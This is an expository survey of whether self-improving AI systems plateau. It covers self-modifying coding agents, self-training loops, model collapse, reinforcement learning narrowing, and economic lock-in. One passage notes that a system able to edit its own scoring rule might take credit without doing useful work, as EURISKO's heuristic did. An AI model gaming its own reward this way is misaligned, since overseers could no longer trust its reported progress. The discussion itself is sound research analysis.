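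| System and its measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score is clearly a poor guide to its descendants. The clade estimate is better in every column, but by very different amounts. In the unweighted SWE-bench figures, its lead over SICA is only 0.07. The comparison also favours the clade estimate in one respect, because it uses results from an agent's other descendants, which an agent's own score can't include. (The team removed the branch containing the best descendant from the calculation, so the estimate doesn't simply contain the answer.)

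The gains in final performance were modest. SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine all started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 task evaluations. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 40.0 percent, SICA 50.0 percent (30 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent (32 tasks) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7 percent (34 tasks). On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3 percent, and the three systems reached 25.4, 27.1 and 30.5 percent, in the same order. The savings in computing time were larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine took 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Part of the saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel and dropping weak agents early, which makes the search more efficient but doesn't help it escape a local optimum.

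These results also make the advantage of an archive over greedy search look less certain than the original table suggests. In the original experiments, the archive beat greedy selection by about 10 points on SWE-bench. Here the difference between the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA was 2 tasks out of 60, even though SICA began to fail repeatedly after 360 evaluations and couldn't use the rest of its budget. But the budget was only enough to test about 13 agents on all 60 tasks, so the archive had little time to prove useful.

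### Letting the system change how it changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its tools and workflow, but a fixed, hand-written procedure turns its test results into instructions for the next change. This design works for coding because solving coding tasks and modifying an agent's own code take similar skills. An agent that gets better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

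*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs the task and another modifies the whole program, including itself. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in the main experiments, so the agents could edit only part of the search.

The extra freedom made little difference on coding. The median score over five runs rose from 14.0 to 34.0 percent on the 50-task Polyglot sample, about the same as with the original system. It made more difference outside coding. In predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71.0 percent, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of zero. But when the team rewrote the original system's procedure by hand to suit the new tasks, it reached 59.0 percent, and the remaining gap was not statistically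 significant. The starting score of zero is also misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format.

One experiment comes close to showing an actual trap. The team took hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics and set them to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the modifying part and gave it 50 iterations to improve the part that does the grading. After those iterations, the median score was still zero with the original modifying part, but 63.0 percent with one from the earlier runs. Moving only the modifying part gave 62.0 percent, so nearly all of the benefit came from better methods of improvement, such as keeping a record of which changes had worked.

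By the test in the first section, the original system looks stuck, since a better design existed on the same budget. But it was on a plateau rather than at a local optimum. As long as its answers had the wrong format, almost every change scored zero, so the scores gave no guidance. It was also stuck only because the researchers had frozen the modifying part. When they unfroze it and allowed 200 iterations, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61.0 percent and those with previous experience reached 64.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The starting point strongly affected how quickly the system improved but had little measurable effect on its final score. This is evidence against lasting path dependence, though only for one task.

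*Hyperagents* also describes an escape from what it explicitly calls a local optimum. In the robotics task, agents write a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall earns a good score, but jumping earns a better one, and a robot has to crouch before it can jump. The hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that led to jumping, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck with robots that stood tall. This is the clearest escape in these experiments, but the local optimum is in the robot's behaviour. The result shows that a self-modified agent can write a reward function that helps a robot avoid a local optimum, but it doesn't show that the agent can escape one in its own design.

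### Sharing discoveries between lines

An archive can preserve a good idea without spreading it to other branches. If one branch develops a better search tool and another develops a better editing tool, agents in each branch have to reinvent the other's tool. Combining branches allows larger jumps, because a single modification can bring in several changes that took another branch many steps to develop.

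In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents in different branches learn from one another. Each iteration selects two parents, and each parent receives the code changes and test logs of both before modifying itself. The selection rule multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of the most similar agents. The rule therefore favours some agents that hill-climbing on score alone would ignore. For example, an agent with a score of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.25 gets 0.225, which ranks it above an agent with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.09, which gets 0.18.

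When each system produced 60 new agents, the group method scored 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 percent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 percent. The team identified nine tools that drove the improvements. The group method's best agent had eight of them, and the other system's best agent had five. The four tools that agent lacked had all appeared in its system's archive, but in branches it didn't descend from.

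This is good evidence that separate branches waste discoveries, but weaker evidence of a trap, since the isolated line could still have invented the missing tools with more time. Self-modification also explains only part of the increase from 20.0 to 71.0 percent, because both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. The comparison between the two systems is fairer because both made the same switch. However, Weng and colleagues' main comparison rests on a single result for each method, and they estimate that one SWE-bench run costs about $13,000.

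Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing agents but changed the information an agent sees when it modifies itself. Earlier systems typically show an agent the log of one failed task. The new system sometimes shows it logs from several tasks, which helps it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. At other times it shows how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. With 200 evaluations and 24 modifications, the new system raised an agent's Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 percent. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench, where the starting agent solved 41 of 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 44, and the new system reached 47.

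The large Polyglot gain seems to need both kinds of comparison. The system reached 79.7 percent without the comparison across tasks and 74.6 percent without the comparison across lines, both close to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score. The two kinds of information may reinforce each other, or the run with both may have been lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

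The paper also analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a design is a list of features, each right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the features it needs are right. Better diagnosis leads to faster progress in this model. But the model has no local optima, because correcting any wrong feature always raises the expected score. It therefore explains how comparison can speed up improvement, but can't show that comparison helps a system escape a local optimum. The method also depends on its own history, because it can't compare tasks until an agent has attempted several of them, or compare lines until agents from two lines have attempted the same task.

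### Plateaus that were not the end

A flat score is hard to interpret while a search is still running. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence of this, although its agents don't rewrite themselves. The scaffold stays fixed, and the system evolves what each run starts with, namely the instructions and the files left by earlier agents, which a new agent can inspect and reuse. Three lines of solutions develop in parallel for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a new solution replaces the current one in its line only if it scores better. The tasks are 16 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make predictions from data.

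The researchers also gave a single agent one long session and told it to make 180 attempts. In 14 of the 16 competitions it stopped early, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments, usually explaining that its results had converged or that further gains would be noise. In 11 of those 14 competitions, the full system found a solution with a better score on the same internal test, so the single agent had been wrong to conclude that progress was over. A self-improving system that decides for itself when to stop can therefore stay at a mediocre design that isn't a local optimum.

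Another version kept the three lines but made every agent start from scratch. A rule that stops after three rounds without improvement would have ended these runs after a median of six rounds, but Tan and colleagues let them continue to 20. In 11 of the 16 competitions, the final Kaggle ranking differs from the ranking when the rule would have stopped the run. The system changes its best solution only when it finds a higher internal score, so it must have found higher scores after that point in those competitions. But the ranking improved in only six competitions and got worse in five, and the average share of human teams beaten rose only from 65.8 to 67.3 percent.

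Inherited files made a bigger difference to how long progress lasted. In rounds 16 to 20 of the full system, agents that started from scratch never beat the current solution in their line, while agents with inherited files still did 66.0 percent of the time. The full system beat 71.1 percent of human teams on average. Its lead over the version without inheritance is plausible but uncertain, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

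In 8 of the 14 runs that lasted at least 10 rounds, the parallel line that finished best was not leading at the midpoint, so a system that kept only the leader would have dropped the eventual winner. This doesn't prove that the early leader was trapped, because it might have caught up with the extra attempts it would then have received. But it does show that a line's current score is an unreliable reason to abandon it, which fits the low correlations that Wang and colleagues found for coding agents.

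### The parts that people fixed

All of these systems use scores on a limited set of tasks to decide which agents to keep, so the winner's score tends to be too high. If 40 equally good agents each had a 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best would typically score about 64 percent by luck. The effect is smaller in practice because agents consistently pass or fail many tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested their best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, its score fell from 38.0 to 30.7 percent while the starting agent's stayed at about 14 percent, so roughly a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

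Self-modified agents get mixed results on benchmarks they weren't developed on. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2 to 28.9 percent, so some of its improvements were general. But in the Mendel experiments, the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine developed on Polyglot scored 13.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 16.7 percent. The Mendel system's agent scored 26.7 percent.

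A system's internal score can also rise steadily while its performance on the actual task gets worse. In one of the Kaggle competitions that Tan and colleagues traced in detail, the system's internal score improved by 10 percent over the run, but the share of human teams it beat fell from 31.5 to 26.0 percent. The competition required predictions about a later period, while the internal test used random rows from the earlier period. Because the internal score didn't show the decline, a better search would only have taken the system further from a good solution.

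People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents. A poor rule could keep a system from finding good designs however well its agents write code, and the system can't fix a rule it isn't allowed to edit. But a system that can edit its scoring rule may find a way to take credit without doing anything useful, as EURISKO's heuristic did. *Hyperagents* reports preliminary work on letting the system revise how it chooses parents, and notes that keeping the rules fixed made the experiments safer and more stable.

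The frozen language model may be the most important limit. When Zhang and colleagues ran the scaffold that had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 percent. The newer model scored only 19.0 percent in the original scaffold, about the same as the older model. Improving the model and the scaffold together can therefore raise the score much more than improving either alone, and the best scaffold for one model may not be the best for the next.

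An agent built on a newer model can also outscore older agents that have modified themselves. In the Mendel experiments, the starting agent used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and solved 68.3 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks before any self-modification. The best agents in the original Darwin Gödel Machine and Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments scored lower even after self-modification. The comparison is rough because the starting scaffolds may differ, but it suggests that replacing the model can raise the score by more than a long search for a better scaffold. None of these systems could replace its own model. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because of the computing power it would take.

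## Do models that train on their own outputs stop improving?

Unlike the coding agents in the previous section, which left their language model's weights unchanged, a model that trains on its own outputs updates its weights. In the usual loop, the model generates several answers to each problem, judges them and trains on the ones it judged best. The updated model then starts the next round. The loop needs a supply of problems but not their correct answers.

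A model can improve by training on outputs it selects itself because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, takes much less skill than solving it. If a model recognises good answers more often than it produces them, the answers it selects are better than its average answer, and training on them raises the average.

### The gap between generating and verifying

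Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the **generation-verification gap** and define it as

gap(f) = J(f, filtered by its own verdicts) − J(f)

Here f is the model and J is the average score of its answers, such as the share that are correct. Each round raises the score by roughly the gap, minus whatever the training step fails to copy.

A small example shows why the gains stop. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are right, 30 contain blunders that the model can detect and 20 contain subtle errors that it can't. The model rejects the 30 blunders and trains on the other 70 answers, of which 71 percent are right. The gap in accuracy between the answers it keeps and all its answers is 21 points. If training works perfectly, the next 100 answers include 71 right ones and 29 with subtle errors. The model now accepts all of them, so the gap is zero and more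 rounds change nothing, even though 29 answers are still wrong.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which are pretrained models with no further tuning. They sampled 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and had the same model give a brief justification and a verdict on each answer. Filtering by these verdicts did not improve the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter (0.5B) version of Qwen-1.5. It raised the 7B version's accuracy by 4.1 points from 53.2 percent, and the 72B version's by 3.6 points from 74.6 percent. The 72B version gained fewer points than the 7B version, but its gain was larger as a share of its remaining errors.

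When the team repeated the loop, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. It closed about equally fast in models from 7B to 72B parameters. The larger models started from a higher level but didn't keep improving for more rounds.

The gap also depends on the task. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72B version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8 percent, and filtering added 17.0 points, but the smaller versions had almost no gap. Checking a sudoku is easy in principle, but a model still has to be able to do it. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than 1 point. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

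Later work complicates the result for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with enough exposure to the fact. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real facts such as share prices and basketball scores. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that a model knows too little to judge a fact or that it has already learned it. An average over many trivia questions may hide the facts that a model can recognise but not yet produce.

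### Does judgement keep up?

The loop could continue if the model became a better judge as it became a better solver. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with two equations:

dUₛ/dt = −αE and dUᵥ/dt = −βE

Uₛ is the uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers and Uᵥ is the uncertainty of the answers it selects, so lower values are better. E is a driving force that grows with the gap between them, and α and β determine how strongly it improves each one. If the force is proportional to the gap and α is greater than β, the gap shrinks exponentially, and the ordinary answers improve in total by

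total gain = initial gap × α / (α − β)

The model improves by exactly the initial gap if its judgement doesn't improve at all (β = 0), and by twice that if judgement improves half as fast as solving. If judgement kept up with solving, the gap would never close and the equations would predict no plateau. The plateau therefore depends on the assumption that solving improves faster than judgement (α > β). In the experiments the gap did narrow, and exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini well. But uncertainty measures a model's confidence, and a model can also become more confident in wrong answers.

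*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, compares a model's own judgement with an answer key. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles about two or three people who either always lie or always tell the truth, then tested it on puzzles with up to eight people. Before training, the model solved 31.0 percent.

| Labels used in training | Puzzles solved |
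|---|---|
| Own labels, one round | 40.7% |
| Own labels, two rounds | 43.3% |
| Own labels, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Answer key, one round | 46.6% |
| Own labels for one round, then answer key | 53.2% |
| Own labels for two rounds, then answer key | 52.6% |

Progress had probably stopped after the second round. The 44.1 percent is the best of four third-round runs that differed in how strictly the model judged, and the other three scored between 40.4 and 42.6 percent, below the second round's best. But the model could still improve, since one round with correct labels then added about 9 points.

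Larger models may be better able to improve without the answer key. Qi and colleagues also had models criticise and revise their own answers, then learn from cases where a revision turned an apparently wrong answer into an apparently right one. This raised the 12B model's score from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, close to the 53.6 percent it reached after one round with the answer key, but the 1B model gained nothing. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the 12B model judges its own answers, because a second round with the answer key might have raised its score further, as it did for the 4B model when it moved on to harder puzzles.

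### Model collapse

A model can get worse when it trains on its own unfiltered output. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, published in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, drew wide attention to this problem. When each generation of models learned from the previous generation's text, rare content disappeared first, and eventually the output barely resembled the original data, a process the paper called **model collapse**. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

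Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose a word occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences that the current model wrote. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the word. If so, the next model can't learn the word or pass it on.

The main reply is that developers can keep the real data. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), collapse doesn't occur if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. A simple case where a model learns only the average of some quantity shows why. Each generation produces a new batch of data, the same size as the original, and random sampling gives each batch's average an error with variance v. If every generation learns only from the latest batch, the errors add up, and the variance reaches 100v after 100 generations. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only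 1/n of the data when it is added, so its error contributes v/n². The total variance is then v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65v.

Keeping the real data prevents model collapse, but the synthetic batches add no information about the quantity being estimated, so the estimate never gets better than the one from the real data alone. Self-improving AI can therefore avoid model collapse, but doing so doesn't ensure progress.

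### How reinforcement learning narrows the search

Filtering a model's outputs can still leave them less varied. Song and colleagues tracked **pass@k**, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the 7B model became more reliable while the range of problems it could sometimes solve shrank. Correct labels prevented this, but using the 72B model as the judge didn't, because the 7B model still settled on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

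Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train reasoning models, relies on correct labels. The model attempts each problem several times, and an automatic checker compares the answers with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Because the checker is outside the model, the model can keep improving even where it can't reliably judge its own answers.

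RLVR can still narrow the range of answers. Suppose a model uses strategy A on half its attempts at a problem and strategy B on a tenth. Both always give the right answer, and all other attempts fail. A basic form of reinforcement learning reinforces each strategy in proportion to how often the model uses it, so it reinforces A five times as strongly as B. A's lead grows even though B is just as good. This does no harm on the current problem, but a later problem may be solvable only with B.

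The rarer strategy may be the better one. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) simulates a case in which a common action earns a lower reward than a rare one. Early in training, the model reinforces the common action and neglects the better one. A model gets no signal about a strategy it never tries, and a strategy it uses once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in eight attempts at a problem.

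Narrowing may eventually reduce ordinary accuracy too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of usable strategies a model needs for a given accuracy. The bound grows roughly as N raised to the power of the accuracy, where N is the number of problems. With 10,000 problems, going from 50 to 80 percent accuracy makes the bound about 16 times as large. In this theory, training reduces the number of strategies until the model can no longer sustain its accuracy. The result assumes that different problems mostly have different answers, and the bound leaves out a constant factor, so it can't predict when a particular model would fail.

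### Do trained models solve anything new?

A model can get better at solving problems in a single attempt while solving fewer problems when given many attempts. For example, a base model with a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems would solve about 5 of them with one attempt each, but practically all of them with 256 attempts each. A trained model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20 would solve 80 with either one attempt or 256.

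Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Given enough attempts, the base models could solve almost all the problems that the trained models could.

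Lucky guesses over many attempts don't seem to explain the base model's results. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest GSM8K problems that the models sometimes solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test. Less random output doesn't fully explain the narrowing either, because making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap.

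One reply was that the training runs had been too short. Researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5B model called ProRL for much longer than usual and reported that it solved problems its base model could not. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested ProRL with very large numbers of attempts and found that it had gained the ability to solve some problems but lost the ability to solve a larger number. In a task about counting legs, ProRL solved 28 percent of the questions on the first attempt and the base model solved 4 percent. After 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved 40 percent and ProRL 30 percent. The losses were mostly small. Across six comparisons of models from 1.5B to 14B, the trained versions kept at least 93 percent of what the base models could solve.

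Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model reached 93.3 percent after 8,192 attempts and ProRL reached 83.3 percent, a difference of three problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. A model with more varied output therefore has an advantage on this test even if its reasoning is no better.

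The dispute is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model would ever solve it given unlimited attempts. By this definition, training expands capability only if it makes a new problem solvable, and otherwise it improves efficiency at most. But a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so almost nothing would count as new. For a self-improving system, it is more useful to ask what the model can solve in a feasible number of attempts. Raising the chance of finding a solution from one in a billion to one in ten per attempt is a practical gain, even if the definition classes it as efficiency.

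By 2026, the evidence partly supported both sides. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. It describes the early phase as bringing out patterns dormant since pretraining, and the later phase as making the model more reliable at what it could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The early rise in *Ring-Zero* counts against the view that reinforcement learning can only narrow a model, but the levelling off suggests that a run from one base model gradually uses up the new solutions it can find.

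### Does the order of training matter?

Two runs can start from the same pretrained model, use the same data and still produce different models, because random seeds affect the order of the data and any newly added weights. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On examples that swapped the subject and object of a sentence, their scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Runs can therefore score about the same on the test used to select them and differ greatly on a task that a later generation will need.

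Path dependence should be stronger when a model produces its own training data. The text used in ordinary pretraining doesn't depend on what the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model's early attempts determine what it learns from next. A strategy that gets ahead by luck could therefore stay ahead permanently.

In two studies, whether a model received outside answers early in training had little effect on its final score. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B first on easy puzzles and then on harder ones. When the second stage used the answer key, the model ended at 53.3 percent whether the first stage had used the answer key or the model's own labels, so its early mistakes did no measurable lasting harm. Sun and colleagues gave two models outside answers at the start of training, evenly throughout, or near the end. In three of the four comparisons, the final scores differed by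 about 1 point or less. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, which scored 2.2 points higher when the outside answers came early rather than late.

Earlier training can still affect a model in ways its answers don't show. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact and then trained them on a changed version. The models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify statements. In a self-training loop, such a model might approve outdated answers that it would no longer produce.

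Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new things, which researchers call **loss of plasticity**. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks, one after another. Accuracy on new tasks was as high as 89 percent early on but fell to 77 percent by the 2,000th task, about what a linear model achieves. Continually resetting a few little-used units kept the networks able to learn. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on facts unrelated to those they had already learned, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

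Loss of plasticity and a closed generation-verification gap can both cause a plateau in self-training. Sun and colleagues found that a 1B model that had been through the full training process improved much more slowly during self-training than one at an earlier stage. They attribute this to a smaller remaining gap, but loss of plasticity might have the same effect. Training on correct labels can distinguish the two explanations, because a model limited only by a closed gap should still learn from them. Gemma 3 4B did, so loss of plasticity doesn't explain its plateau.

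### What gets progress going again?

The best-supported remedy is an outside verifier. Correct labels added about 9 points in the puzzle experiment and stopped the loss of variety in Song and colleagues' experiment. An imperfect judge can also help if its errors differ from the model's own. Song and colleagues found that two methods of self-verification often disagreed, and that keeping only the answers that passed both raised the gap for Qwen-2 1.5B to 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 and 2.8 for each method alone. Answer keys and tests are available for much of mathematics and programming, but they are harder to get for open-ended research, where a self-improving AI would need them most.

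Fresh data from a stronger model can work too. Yue and colleagues compared a 7B base model with a version that had learned from the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, this version stayed ahead of the base model no matter how many attempts each was given. The benefit depends on how much better the teacher is. When Sun and colleagues added answers from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.4 points higher on MATH than with self-training alone, but 0.8 points lower on GSM8K, where it had already nearly caught up with its teacher. The most capable model in the world has no stronger teacher, but it could still learn from models that are better at particular tasks.

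New tasks without new labels help less. After one round of self-training, Gemma 3 4B reached 44.8 percent when it moved on to harder puzzles and 43.3 percent when it repeated the easy ones. This difference is within the variation between test runs.

Some stalls come more from the training procedure than from the model. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from a fixed reference copy of the model. This keeps training stable, but a change that raises the reward can still lower the overall score if it increases the penalty by more. The model can then get stuck at a local optimum created by the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports long runs that levelled off or suddenly got worse. The researchers replaced the reference copy with a more recent one and cleared the optimizer's record of past updates, which let training progress again. Because they did both at once,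 the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

The case for restarting from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, is more indirect. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell as training went on, so an earlier checkpoint should still produce some of the rare solutions that the final model has lost. A developer could train from it in a different direction, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine branches from its archive. But these experiments don't compare restarting with continuing, so they can't show whether the recovered variety would lead to a better model or just to the same plateau.

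## Can AI research as a whole be locked into one approach?

A stalled model can start improving again with outside help, such as a stronger teacher model, and that help comes from the wider field of AI research. If nearly everyone in the field builds the same kind of system, there may be no better teacher, and every line of AI systems could stop at about the same level. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the similar problem of how an industry can settle on one technology when another would have served it better.

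### How early adopters can decide the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each chooses whichever is worth more to them at the time and keeps it. Arthur assumes **increasing returns to adoption**, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it, for example because experience with it leads to better versions.

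Suppose each person initially values their preferred technology at 10 points and the other at 8, and each adoption adds 1 point to the value of the technology chosen. If three people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 11 points from A and 10 from B, so they choose A. If the two are tied, people choose the one they prefer. The table shows what happens when the same six people arrive in different orders.

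| Order of arrival | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three who prefer A, then three who prefer B | A, A, A, A, A, A | A wins for good |
| Three who prefer B, then three who prefer A | B, B, B, B, B, B | B wins for good |
| Alternating, starting with one who prefers A | A, B, A, B, A, B | Still open at 3–3 |

Once either technology leads by three adopters, everyone chooses the leader and the lead can only grow. Arthur calls this **lock-in**. Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, so each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If the first person happens to prefer A, A's chance rises to two thirds, and if the second does too, it rises to five sixths. Lock-in takes nine adopters on average. In *Path Dependence*, an overview of this research, Puffert gives a version in which each adoption adds only a tenth as much value. A technology then needs a lead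 of 21, which takes 441 adopters on average, but one of the two still wins.

Neither technology is better for everyone in this example, but Arthur also describes a case where one is better in the long run. Everyone gets 10 points from A and 4 from B at the start, and each adoption adds 0.1 points to A or 0.3 to B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, while B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. The industry is at a local optimum, although every adopter chose the best option available.

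Lock-in depends on returns that keep rising. Arthur notes that if experience stops adding value at some point, two competing technologies can share the market.

### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming, and Remington took over production in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rival designs had no arms that could jam. Touch typing appeared later that decade, and its teachers used Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists more reason to learn QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry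 was settling on the layout, just as the original reason for it was disappearing.

David identifies three causes. The typist's skill and the keyboard had to match, the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it, and retraining a typist was expensive. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

David also thought that QWERTY was the wrong choice. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from 1932, gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. According to Puffert, it showed that the experiments behind the large claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert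 adds that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates the advantage at about 10 percent. These criticisms mostly don't affect David's account of how QWERTY won, but a disadvantage of a few percent makes QWERTY a weak example of harm from lock-in.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have lasting effects. Sometimes the result is as good as any alternative, and sometimes people regret it later but couldn't have known better. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people knew of a better option that was worth the cost of switching but didn't take it. They consider this rare, because someone usually stands to profit from correcting the mistake. For example, in Arthur's second case, a company that owned B could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. At the outset, this would cost 63 points in total,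 because B would need 20 adoptions to become as attractive as A. If the company waited until 90 people had chosen A, B would need 50 adoptions to catch up, and the cost would be about 380 points.

Experiments give their view some support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether laboratory markets would stay with an inferior product, and found no case where they did. The best historical counterexample may be Britain's small coal wagons, which stayed in use until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites an estimate that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But mining companies and other firms owned many of the wagons, the law protected their rights, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Change came only after the government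 nationalised both the railways and the mines.

Liebowitz and Margolis mainly want to know whether markets waste opportunities that people could have recognised. Self-improving AI can get stuck below the level the field could have reached even if nobody could have known that another approach was better. Nuclear power may have got stuck in this way. Engineers adapted the dominant "light-water" reactor from submarines and rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War. Their experience with it then made it the sensible choice for new plants. Robin Cowan, whose work Puffert summarises, argued that other designs might have been better with equal development. This is hard to confirm because no other design was developed as much.

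### Chips, software and skills

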